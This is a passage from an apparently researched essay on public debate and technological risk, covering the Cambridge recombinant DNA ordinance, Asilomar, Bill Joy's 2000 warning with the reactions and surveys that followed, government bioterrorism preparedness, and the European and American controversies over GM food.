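| Local oversight | A biohazards committee at each institution | The same, with a technician and an outside resident on it, plus a city committee that inspected laboratories |
| P3 experiments | A weakened (EK2) strain for some | An EK2 strain or safer for all |
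| Experiments needing stricter containment than P3 with EK2 | Some allowed | None allowed |
| Workers' health | Monitoring by the institution | Also checks for escaped bacteria in workers' intestines, and reports of unusual illnesses to the city |

The city could fine an offender $200 a day and close the laboratory. If the NIH later moved an experiment to a lower containment level, researchers in Cambridge would still need approval from the city's committee.

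Park and Thacher thought the board's terms significantly stricter than those of the NIH, while the *Crimson* calls them only slightly more stringent. Most of the technical demands were modest, since the citizens accepted the federal system of containment and tightened it in places. They changed oversight more, giving people with no stake in the results some of the supervision that the federal guidelines had largely left to scientists themselves.

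The board seems to have done its job well. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Meselson, who supported it, both told The Harvard Crimson that its work had impressed them. The NIH guidelines dealt mainly with short-term risks, but the board noticed that an escaped organism might cause a disease that took years to appear. It therefore asked for a national register of people who worked with recombinant DNA, so that researchers could follow their health over time.

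Cambridge is good evidence that public debate can produce action, because without the newspaper story and the hearing there would have been no ordinance. The federal rules are much weaker evidence, since the NIH had finished its guidelines by the day of the hearing, and they grew out of a process that specialists had begun three years earlier. The debate also delayed research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, by seven months according to The Economist's *One city's concern*.

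### Why Congress passed no law

In 1977 members of Congress drafted bills to regulate the research, and a federal task force recommended comprehensive legislation. None of the bills became law.

Many biologists lobbied against the bills. They argued that earlier warnings had exaggerated the hazards, that a special law would create a costly bureaucracy and hold back medical research, and that the government already had enough power under existing public health law. They had an interest in avoiding regulation, but the evidence also increasingly supported their view of the hazards. Nearly all the work used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for about fifty years. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that nobody was likely to turn K-12 into a dangerous germ by accident. It is hard to say whether the lobbying or the evidence did more to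 stop the bills, since legislators encountered both at the same time and heard much of the evidence from the lobbyists.

The NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and kept loosening them afterwards. It could do this without a vote in Congress, an advantage of guidelines over a statute. The guidelines fit David Collingridge's advice to choose measures that are easy to correct when making decisions in ignorance. Cambridge was slower to relax its rules. Its *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (1993) still forbade work at the highest level of containment.

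### Who decided what the question was

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a success for openness. Researchers saw a possible danger before anyone had been hurt, said so in public, stopped work and agreed on precautions. The government had interim rules in place within a day, whereas laws on new technologies usually take years and often follow a disaster.

Krimsky, the historian Susan Wright and Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, are more critical. They argue that the experts narrowed the question to laboratory safety in order to keep control of it. Biologists have much more authority on whether a bacterium can escape through a ventilation duct than on whether anyone should redesign living things, or who should profit.

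There is good evidence that the narrowing began early. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people argued until midnight over whether genetic engineering was right at all. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards, according to a 1978 account that Cobb quotes. The public worried about more than escaped germs. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the American and German debates, finds that the public often saw recombinant DNA as the start of genetic engineering in humans.

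Some scientists openly wanted to keep outsiders away. Sidney Udenfriend, who sat on the NIH advisory committee, feared "brush fires if we get communities involved in deciding biohazards" and expected that laypeople who questioned one kind of research would go on to question others. At Asilomar, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried that the proposed precautions would become legislation.

However, a wish for control does not explain everything. Scientists who cared only about control would probably not have published a letter about the dangers of their own work in 1973, or invited reporters to watch them argue in 1975. The narrow question was also practical because people could answer it. Sullivan, who was not a biologist, gave the Cambridge board much the same question, and the board reached a unanimous decision within months. The board did object to the question's limits. It wrote in its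 final report that the wider social and ethical issues needed the broadest possible discussion, and that knowledge could not justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks".

The critics are probably right that experts set the agenda, and partly right about why. Their case is stronger for what happened after the conference. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976, and the race to make insulin from bacteria began. Yi notes that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules during that race, and he finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the use of the technique. The participants at Asilomar might have foreseen this problem if they had discussed money.

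The argument resumed around the fiftieth anniversary. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) wrote that Asilomar's legacy is less its specific rules than its approach to scientific self-regulation, which people now celebrate as a model. In February 2025 more than 300 people met at the same place for "The Spirit of Asilomar" conference. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists regulators, social scientists, artists and 60 younger delegates among them, and the five themes included pathogen research and biological weapons. The Center for Genetics and Society (2025) republished a description of the opening night, when some 75 participants threw sand into a pit on the beach to symbolically bury the 1975 meeting. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food, complained about the conference's restrictions on the press.

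According to Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of genetic modification, the 2025 conference failed to produce a joint statement. The scientists of 1975 had stopped their own experiments and needed agreed rules before they could resume them. The 2025 participants were not in that position, so their failure to agree doesn't show that a wide agenda and a varied guest list make agreement impossible. People still cite the 1975 meeting when they argue about newer research, including both critics and defenders of work on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

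### Whether the rules averted anything

The accidents that people feared in 1975 have not happened. The rules may have prevented them, or there may have been little to prevent.

The history after 1978 supports the second explanation. Far more laboratories took up the technique, under looser rules, and no new epidemic or wave of cancers followed. If the strict rules had been containing a serious danger, some sign of it should have appeared when the NIH relaxed them. This is not quite proof, since researchers kept using weakened strains and basic precautions, and a very rare accident could still happen. But the strict version of the rules probably prevented little harm.

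Some scientists think they should have known this at the time. Alexander Rich, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the National Academies ten years later that many researchers considered Asilomar a mistake, because careful study of the evidence would have shown that the risks were "in fact imaginary". Experiments that two British researchers presented at Asilomar partly support this view, since they suggested that K-12 was unlikely to pass its DNA to other gut bacteria. But nobody there could say what animal or virus genes would do inside a bacterium, and scientists had stopped the experiments that might settle the question. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines and so had his own decisions to defend, says that we should judge the conference only by what people knew then. By that standard the pause looks reasonable, because it was short,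 easy to reverse, and limited to a few kinds of experiment whose worst outcome nobody could estimate.

The rules may also have prevented some ordinary infections. Before the controversy, many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Training and better equipment would have made such laboratories safer whatever the risk from recombinant DNA, though there are no good figures for how much safer.

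The public debate gave would-be attackers few ideas because participants hardly discussed deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in those years, told the *Crimson* that the Cambridge debate "completely ignored" bioterrorism and dealt almost entirely with accidents. As a result, the public never considered what may have been the most serious danger. The debate also cannot have prompted the Soviet expansion, which Moscow had approved almost two years before the scientists' letter appeared in *Science*.

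## What the public and governments knew around 2000

In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology, published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which warned that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering on the scale of molecules) and robotics might lead to human extinction. Its author, Bill Joy, was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He included machines more intelligent than people under robotics, so his warning covered much of what people now fear from AI. He thought there had been clear warnings of these dangers for years, but that public discussion of them was "clearly inadequate".

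Surveys and government documents from those years give some evidence of whether he was right about how little people knew, but less evidence of whether their lack of knowledge mattered.

### Joy's argument

Joy compared the new technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. To build a nuclear weapon, a country needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes usually needed large facilities. He expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so that an individual or small group could cause mass destruction with the right knowledge, which is easy to copy.

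Joy was most afraid of self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but something that copies itself can start small and spread out of control. He imagined an engineered plague, molecular machines that multiplied until they destroyed the living world, and intelligent robots that built improved copies of themselves and displaced humanity. The argument is much stronger for the plague than for the machines, because viruses already copy themselves, whereas in 2000 nobody had built a robot or a molecular machine that could survive and multiply in the wild. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular machines was quite likely within 20 years, but it has not happened.

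He also had an explanation for the silence. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies to sell them, and there was no profit in publicising the dangers.

His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected building defences because he thought they would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. His model was President Nixon's decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that enforcement would require inspecting private companies on an unprecedented scale, and that people would resist losing privacy and trade secrets. He did not discuss the Soviet Union's violation of the treaty that followed Nixon's decision, although Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged it eight years earlier. The violation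 is a serious problem for his proposal, since inspectors would find forbidden knowledge even harder to detect than weapons factories.

Joy hoped for a much larger discussion among people from many different backgrounds, but the steps he had taken involved meetings that few ordinary voters attend. He had raised the subject at two Aspen Institute events and had suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up as part of its work with the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957.

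If knowledge alone enables mass destruction, as Joy argued, it may be unwise to tell the readers of a popular magazine that a lone biologist could start a plague. Joy gave no technical instructions, so at most he risked drawing attention to a dangerous idea (an attention hazard). That risk was probably small, because novelists had already used the idea. Joy himself took it from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, which he had read almost 20 years before.

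### How other technologists responded

The essay got a lot of attention at first. Markoff (2000) reported on it the day the magazine went on sale, noting that such warnings had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, while Joy was one of the industry's leading engineers. Joy appeared that week on NPR, CNN, Fox News, *Good Morning America* and several other programmes, according to *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy*. Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* that in October Joy was still giving talks or publishing articles on the subject at least once a week.

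His own industry was less interested. Three weeks after publication, Joy said in an interview for *Valley to Bill Joy* (Chaudhry, 2000) that "there has not been a broad outpouring of concern within the industry." He added that ordinary people seemed to understand the point more easily. That was only his impression, as no pollster appears to have asked how many people had heard of the essay.

Those who did respond gave very different reasons for rejecting it. The roboticist Hans Moravec told Chaudhry that people would inevitably turn into robots, and that this was desirable. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, called relinquishment foolish because other countries might develop whatever the United States gave up. Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft told Markoff that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, probably because change frightened them. Past false alarms are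 a fair reason to be sceptical of a new one, but they are not evidence about how easy it is to engineer a virus.

Others said that none of this was new. John Koza, a professor of genetic programming, pointed out that scientists had discussed the dangers of AI and genetic engineering in the early 1990s. Joy had already complained in the essay that people kept telling him experts had written about everything he feared, and he asked whether any of it had reached the public. He and Koza could both be right, since experts could have discussed the dangers without the public hearing about them.

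Sid Karin, who directed a national supercomputing partnership, disagreed with most of Joy's analysis but welcomed the essay. Karin thought scientists and engineers had a duty to join the discussion and would deserve what they got if they left it to politicians and pundits.

Joy first became alarmed in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil met him in a hotel bar and gave him part of a forthcoming book. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) largely agreed with Joy about the dangers. He expected that an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he thought the action Joy wanted would increase the danger, because a ban on a whole field would drive it underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

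Kurzweil preferred narrow prohibitions, such as one proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building machines that could replicate in a natural environment. Merkle had designed a system in which each machine would need instructions from a secure central computer before it could copy itself. This was Kurzweil's best technical safeguard, but he admitted that it would not work for living things, which he thought would pose a danger first.

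He took some comfort from computer viruses, which had done less than 0.1 per cent as much damage as computers and networks had done good. He accepted that viruses do not kill people, but argued that society would respond much more vigorously to something that did. The comparison seems to me too optimistic about how defences develop, because engineers improved theirs through years of attacks that were harmless or merely expensive, and nobody would want to learn to stop engineered plagues by living through them.

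In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected that Joy had forecast the future from technology alone, a mistake they said optimists and pessimists both make. In 1940, for example, the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon power homes and cars, but he overlooked the engineering problems, the costs and the protests. Joy wrote that humanity had "no plan, no control, no brakes", and Brown and Duguid replied that laws, institutions and public opinion were the brakes.

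Brown and Duguid's main example of society slowing a technology was genetically modified (GM) food, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until protesters, regulators and shoppers forced companies to retreat. But this example shows only that society can slow a technology that people are already arguing about. Brown and Duguid described nanotechnology as so obscure that few people had any idea what it was, and they conceded that anyone who wanted a public discussion of it would first have to do a good deal of shouting.

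They thought exaggerated threats could lead to harmful responses, as when Thomas Malthus's predictions of overpopulation helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor in the nineteenth century. They also thought gloom could persuade people that nothing would help. Still, they supported Joy's decision to speak out, because a warning may lead society to prevent the disaster. This is a version of the claim that public debate makes catastrophe less likely, though they offered it mostly as a hope.

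Brown and Duguid were most dismissive about intelligent machines. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2000, where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. Computers have since learned to converse fluently, which Brown and Duguid considered well beyond them. But these experts would have told a member of the public in 2000 that there was nothing to worry about, so ignorance was not the only reason for a lack of concern about AI.

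### Biotechnology: much concern, mostly about food

People knew far more about biotechnology than about AI, or at least had more opinions on it. The European Commission's *The Europeans and biotechnology* (2000) is based on interviews held in every European Union country between 1 November and 15 December 1999. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) gives the sample as 16,082 people aged 15 and over. Interviewers described seven uses of biotechnology in a sentence each, and asked whether each was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged.

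In one survey, Europeans liked genetic tests and medicines made by modified bacteria, were neutral about GM crops, and opposed GM food and animal cloning. Allum, Bauer and colleagues, in *Biotechnology and the European public*, drew a similar contrast between food and medicine from the same survey.

Gaskell reported that opposition to GM food rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999 among the "decided public". He used this term for people who answered all four questions in one of three common patterns.

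| Answers on GM food | Decided public, 1996 | Decided public, 1999 | Whole sample, 1996 | Whole sample, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support it and see no risk | 31% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Support it despite some risk | 30% | 25% | 16% | 11% |
| Oppose it | 39% | 53% | 20% | 24% |
| Gave other answers or skipped a question | – | – | 48% | 55% |

Only about a quarter of Europeans were consistent opponents in 1999, and more than half had no clear position. Support fell from 32% of the whole sample to 21%, the biggest change. Opposition also varied widely by country. Among people with a clear position, opponents made up 81% in Greece and 25% in the Netherlands.

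None of the seven uses was a weapon or an experiment on a dangerous germ, so these answers don't show whether people feared an engineered epidemic. Newspapers had raised other concerns. Gaskell found that after Dolly the cloned sheep was announced in February 1997, some headlines moved within a day from celebration to phrases such as "Hitler's dream", and within three days the coverage had turned to eugenics and designer babies. Joy wrote that the public was uneasy about GM food, but that his own main worry was a plague.

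*Europeans, science and technology* (2001) reported a European Commission survey of 16,029 people, carried out between 10 May and 15 June 2001. Only 33.4% felt well informed about science and technology, while 61.4% felt poorly informed. Nearly all (94.6%) wanted the right to choose when it came to GM food, and 85.9% wanted to know more before eating it. More than half (59.4%) thought that GM organisms might harm the environment, while 28.7% had no opinion. Many people therefore wanted a say over GM food without feeling that they understood it. Only 39.7% knew that antibiotics do not work against viruses, up from 27.1% in 1992.

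Americans seem to have heard less about GM food, although they were eating more of it. In a national poll in early 2001 by the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, a research project in Washington, fewer than half said they had heard a great deal or some about GM food sold in shops, and most believed they had never eaten any. By then, according to Joy, the US Department of Agriculture had approved about 50 GM crops for unlimited release.

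### Nanotechnology: little awareness

The 2001 European survey also asked people which scientific developments interested them most. Medicine came first with 60.3%, compared with 27.9% for the Internet, 22.2% for genetics and 3.9% for nanotechnologies. These figures measure interest, and someone who had heard of nanotechnology could still have preferred medicine, but the survey report described nanotechnology as very obscure to the public.

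Cobb and Macoubrie (2004), in *Public perceptions about nanotechnology*, found in a US survey that most people knew little about nanotechnology but expected more benefits than risks. The risk they most wanted to avoid was a loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices, which has little to do with Joy's self-replicating machines. Macoubrie (2005), in *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government*, calls the survey the first nationally representative one on nanotechnology in the United States, and Multimedia Research's *Nanotechnology and the Public* describes it as a telephone survey of 1,536 adults.

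A 2004 British survey for the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found that 29% of people had heard of nanotechnology and 19% could offer some kind of definition. Four years after Joy's week on American television, most people in Britain and the United States still knew almost nothing about one of his three technologies. Without an earlier survey, we can't tell whether he had raised awareness from an even lower level.

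Public awareness of nanotechnology later grew. In a poll of 1,014 American adults reported in Semiconductor Digest's *Survey says Americans fear what they don't know*, 30% knew at least something about it, up from 16% in 2004. Almost half of those who had heard a lot about it saw more benefits than risks, but only 2% of those who had heard nothing did. The pollster, Geoffrey Garin, concluded that people who know less are more fearful. If so, greater awareness might reduce the pressure for action. But people's attitudes could instead explain how much they know, since those who already like technology are more likely to read about it.

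### Artificial intelligence: a question pollsters did not ask

Nobody seems to have asked a representative national sample about the dangers of AI around 2000. The 2001 European survey offered people seven fields of science to choose from, and AI was not among them. By contrast, the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) was the seventh in a series of surveys on biotechnology that began in 1991.

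The lack of polls is weak evidence that the public was unaware of these risks. Governments and companies pay for most polls, and they usually want to know about disputes they already have to deal with, so the choice of questions depends more on their interests than on what the public knows.

Many people had probably come across the idea of dangerous machines in films. When Dixon introduced Joy's warning to newspaper readers in New Jersey, he asked whether the future would be *Star Trek* or *Terminator*, and evidently expected them to understand. Joy told Markoff that the link with science fiction was a problem because it kept people from taking the subject seriously. If he was right, people may have been fairly aware of the idea but not at all concerned about it, and an essay that only informed them of the danger would have changed little.

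### What governments knew

The American government took bioterrorism seriously well before Joy's essay. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, and investigators learned that it had also tried to make biological weapons. By then, defectors had revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

President Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 thriller by Richard Preston about an attack on New York with an engineered virus. American newspapers reported that the book alarmed him enough that he asked officials whether such an attack was realistic. In April 1998 he discussed the threat with a group of scientists that included Joshua Lederberg, the geneticist who had worried about regulation at Asilomar. The following month Clinton announced a plan to stockpile medicines and vaccines. Officials drew antibiotics from the stockpile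 in 2001, after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists.

It is hard to say how much the novel mattered, because the Tokyo attack and the Soviet revelations gave officials good reasons to act even without it. Voters had little to do with the decision. Clinton acted because he and his advisers were worried about the danger, and the measure proved useful, so this case is evidence against the idea that governments act only after a public debate.

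The US Commission on National Security/21st Century had less success. Its chairmen, former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned in 1999 that attacks would probably kill Americans on American soil, possibly in large numbers. They also expected advances in information technology and biotechnology to create new vulnerabilities. In early 2001 the commission recommended a new agency for homeland security. Newspapers gave the proposal little space, and Congress didn't create a homeland security department until 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. More coverage might have helped, but the attacks changed American politics so much that we can't tell how far public debate alone would have moved Congress.

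Intelligence officials and outside experts also considered the threat of biological attacks. In December 2000 the US National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2015*, which predicted that chemical and biological threats would become more widespread. In June 2001 former officials and others took part in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, with former senator Sam Nunn playing the president. The participants soon ran short of vaccine and could not stop the disease from spreading.

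Governments made no comparable effort on AI. Officials thought of computers mainly as a source of economic growth, a military advantage, or networks that an enemy might attack. Classified studies of other dangers may exist, but the published documents show hardly any interest in the possibility that people could lose control of intelligent machines.

Governments probably paid more attention to bioterrorism than to AI because bioterrorism had precedents. Officials could study a real cult and a real Soviet programme, whereas Joy could offer only an argument about machines that did not yet exist, and many experts rejected it. Lack of access does not explain the difference, since Joy, one of the people most worried about intelligent machines, had already advised the White House on computing as co-chairman of a presidential committee on information technology.

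### Early explanations of the neglect

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Nick Bostrom gave an economic reason for their neglect. A country that reduces such a risk pays the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, because the rest goes to other countries and future generations. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the work to others. Bostrom also suspected that films and novels distort people's judgement by making a dramatic struggle seem more plausible than sudden, pointless extinction.

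In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century without a serious setback. He worried that the scientists best able to judge a risky experiment often want it to go ahead. He thought a wider and more detached group should decide which risks were acceptable, an approach closer to the citizens' panel in Cambridge than to the scientists' meeting at Asilomar.

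Richard Posner, an American judge, gave the fullest explanation in *Catastrophe* (2004). He thought most people, including most lawyers and politicians, knew too little science to assess the dangers. People also find it hard to think about very small probabilities, especially of events that have never happened. Politicians serve short terms and have little reason to impose costs now for benefits that may come after they leave office. Posner's remedies relied mainly on better-informed officials and on comparing the costs and benefits of precautions, so he did not share Joy's faith in a wider discussion.

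Most of these explanations apply to bioterrorism as much as to AI. A large biological attack was also unlikely in any one year, and politicians could also have left the cost of preparing for it to their successors, yet Clinton paid for a stockpile. Short terms and poor intuitions about probability may explain why governments did too little about both dangers, but they do not explain why governments did so much more about bioterrorism than about AI. Joy's point about profit does not explain the difference either, because it accounts for the silence of companies better than that of officials. None of these writers tested his explanation against data, and the polls of the time could not have helped them much, because pollsters did not ask about engineered epidemics or uncontrollable machines.

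## Genetically modified food and nanotechnology: a loud debate and a quiet one

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered directly, in most early cases to make the plant survive a weedkiller or produce its own insecticide. American farmers began growing them widely in 1996 and exported part of the harvest to Europe. Over the next few years, Europeans argued fiercely about GM food, while most Americans ate it without much discussion. The beans and maize were largely the same in both places, so comparing the two reactions is a good test of whether people argue most about the most dangerous technologies.

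### How the argument began in Britain

British shoppers accepted GM food at first. In the early 1990s they bought cheese made with an enzyme from modified yeast, and in 1995–96 two supermarket chains introduced a paste made from modified tomatoes, which also sold fairly well. In *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for the British Parliament, Durant and Lindsey (2000) trace the change of mood to two events in 1996.

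In March 1996 the health minister, Stephen Dorrell, announced that doctors had identified a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. The most likely source was beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Ministers had spent years telling the public that British beef was safe. That autumn the first American soya containing GM beans arrived in Europe. Shoppers had been able to avoid the GM tomato paste, but exporters had mixed modified and ordinary soya beans, so people would soon be eating GM soya in processed food that wasn't labelled as containing it.

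Opposition to GM food grew in 1998. The frozen food retailer Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products, the Prince of Wales called for a public debate, and English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, asked for a three-year moratorium on commercial planting. In August, Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. He had not published the experiment, and his institute suspended him.

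On 12 February 1999 *The Guardian* printed a letter, organised by an environmental group, in which some twenty scientists supported Pusztai. GM food then led the news for eight to ten days. Durant and Lindsey found that the tone of coverage depended on whether a newspaper was campaigning, and had little to do with whether it was a tabloid. When the *Daily Mirror* called Tony Blair "The Prime Monster" for eating GM food, *The Daily Telegraph* reported that he had given the food his blessing. Before February, about a third of the articles in campaigning newspapers were commentary, compared with none in the others.

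The newspapers built on existing public concern. A quarter of the articles on GM food in January 1999 also mentioned BSE (mad cow disease). Durant and Lindsey doubt that editors would have campaigned unless they believed their readers already agreed, and they think coverage and opinion then reinforced each other. Competition for circulation also contributed, as the *Daily Mail* and the *Express* tried to outdo each other. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed Pusztai's experiments that June and found them badly flawed, but by then food companies were rapidly giving up GM ingredients.

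### Why Americans argued less

By about 2001, over half of American soya, a quarter of maize and over 70% of cotton came from GM seed, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology. Yet Smith (2004), in *Genetically Modified Foods*, described the American public as "largely unaware and unsure".

American journalists did have a possible food scare to report. In September 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 products. Some people reported allergic reactions, but government scientists tested their blood and found no evidence that StarLink was the cause. The story made national news, but a dramatic event was evidently not enough by itself to bring about a general moratorium in the United States.

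One explanation is that Europeans had less trust in their food regulators. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* attributes much of the difference to recent changes in European politics, which had made the regulation of risks more contentious. In The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, a scholar named Moore also traces Europe's resistance to a loss of confidence in science after events unrelated to genetic engineering, of which BSE is the obvious example.

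Americans also considered the technology more useful. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) analysed a survey in which 69% of Americans called GM food useful, compared with 46% of Europeans.

Later polls cast doubt on the idea that Americans were content with GM food. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* cites a Pew survey in which only 37% of American adults thought GM food safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists in a large American association. Americans may have been uneasy when pollsters raised the subject but not cared enough to press politicians about it. A writer for the Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how people perceive risk, argues that ordinary Americans have no real opinion on GM food, so surveys of their fears are not valid. In either case, the issue was not a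 priority for the public, and politicians had little reason to act.

### The moratorium and the labels

The European Union (EU) stopped approving new GM products in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. This "de facto" moratorium had no basis in law. It lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn. By then food companies had to label any ingredient with more than 0.9% GM material, including oil so refined that no test could detect the modification.

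American rules were much lighter. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided to treat most GM food like any other food. Companies could choose whether to consult the agency before selling a new product, and they didn't have to label it as GM. Congress didn't pass a national disclosure law until 2016.

The difference led to a trade dispute because American farmers were losing sales in Europe. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and its panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay. *Seeds, food and trade wars* treats any direct link between public opinion and the case as weak, and suggests that interest groups on both sides were stirring up the conflict.

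The European debate is still strong evidence that public pressure can produce action. In January 1999 British officials supported GM food, and the food industry had invested in it. Within months the government was reorganising its regulators and supermarkets were looking for non-GM soya. Shoppers could put pressure on supermarkets by buying something else, but they had no such power over a weapons laboratory.

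### How dangerous GM food turned out to be

In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of EU-funded research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by the American National Academies, found no substantiated evidence that food from existing GM crops was less safe than other food. It also compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity and several other conditions in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no difference that suggested GM food was harmful. The comparison would probably have revealed a large effect, but it could have missed a small one.

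GM crops have had some bad effects on farmland. The American committee called weeds that resist weedkillers a major agricultural problem. In British trials that ended in 2003, fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than fields of the ordinary crops, which left less food for birds. Fields of GM maize had more weeds and insects than fields of ordinary maize. The differences came from the weedkillers that farmers used with each crop.

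None of this resembles a catastrophe. Europe's loudest argument about biotechnology in these years concerned a modest danger, and the intensity of the debate differed greatly between two continents that were considering much the same products. If the danger to health was small, Europe's moratorium can't have reduced it by much. But officials in 1999 had far less evidence, and pausing for a few years while it accumulated was more reasonable than it looks today.

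### Availability cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how a small risk can come to seem large. They started from a finding in psychology that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. News coverage makes examples easier to recall, so people become more worried, and their worry encourages more coverage.

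This keeps going partly because people who know little about a subject reasonably take other people's concern as evidence, and pass it on without adding any of their own. It also keeps going because people with doubts stay quiet to avoid seeming callous or in the pay of industry. Activists and companies can start a cascade deliberately by publicising a vivid case. Politicians who want to keep their seats may then pass a law against a trivial risk. Kuran and Sunstein's examples included the 1989 American alarm over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples.

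Their remedies included more peer review, better public information about risks, and more protection for regulators against sudden surges of public demand. They accepted that a cascade can also do good by drawing attention to a real danger that officials have neglected. Harmful and helpful cascades work by the same mechanism, so we can't tell from how fast alarm spreads whether it is justified.

Events in Britain in February 1999 fit the theory quite well. One unpublished experiment on rats led to front-page stories across the country, partly because newspapers and politicians were responding to one another. But the theory explains the timing and intensity of the alarm better than its origin. People had begun to turn against GM food before the letter in *The Guardian*. Gaskell and colleagues also brought together groups in ten European countries, and these groups raised very similar objections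 even though their national newspapers had covered different events.

### What people were objecting to

The main reply to the cascade theory is that many people were judging more than the chance of illness. In the discussion groups, people asked why anyone should alter food that was already good and plentiful, and whether they could trust governments and companies. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) concludes that companies damaged their own cause because people saw them as secretive and aggressive. Patents also raised the question of whether a few firms would control the seed supply. Safety tests do not address any of these objections.

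Gaskell and colleagues tested part of this argument with the 1999 European survey. They sorted respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it would put future generations at risk. The figures cover only the 4,524 respondents who took a side on both questions, a minority of those interviewed.

| View of GM food | Share of this group | Share of them who would encourage it |
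|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | 18% | 52% |
| Benefits but no risks | 14% | 81% |
| Risks but no benefits | 62% | 17% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |

Most people who saw neither risk nor benefit in GM food did not support it. Perceived risk affected support more than twice as much among people who firmly believed in the benefits as among those who saw none. Gaskell and colleagues tentatively concluded that many Europeans stopped thinking about GM food once they had decided it was pointless, and that reassuring them about its safety would therefore achieve little.

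A defender of the cascade theory could answer that the alarm itself made people deny the benefits, since people who dislike a thing tend to see it as both dangerous and useless. Gaskell and colleagues accepted that this was possible, but pointed out that newspapers had also repeatedly warned that mobile phones might damage the brain, and sales still rose every year because people found phones useful. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because shoppers could not avoid unlabelled soya as easily as they could a phone. One survey cannot show which belief came first. I think the cascade made the British argument louder, but most people chose a side based on their views about trust, choice and usefulness.

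### "GM Nation?"

In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, "GM Nation?", before it decided whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. One of the aims quoted by Gaskell (2004) in *Science policy and society* was to inform the government about public views "particularly at the grass roots level". *The origins of the debate* calls the debate an unprecedented experiment for Britain and notes that ministers had promised to take the findings into account.

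The debate lasted six weeks that summer and included 675 public meetings, according to an article from *The Independent* that Açık Radyo republished as *GM crops?*. The public returned 36,557 questionnaires. GMWatch reports that 54% of those who answered never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain and only 8% were happy to eat GM food. Most also thought the crops would benefit producers and not ordinary people.

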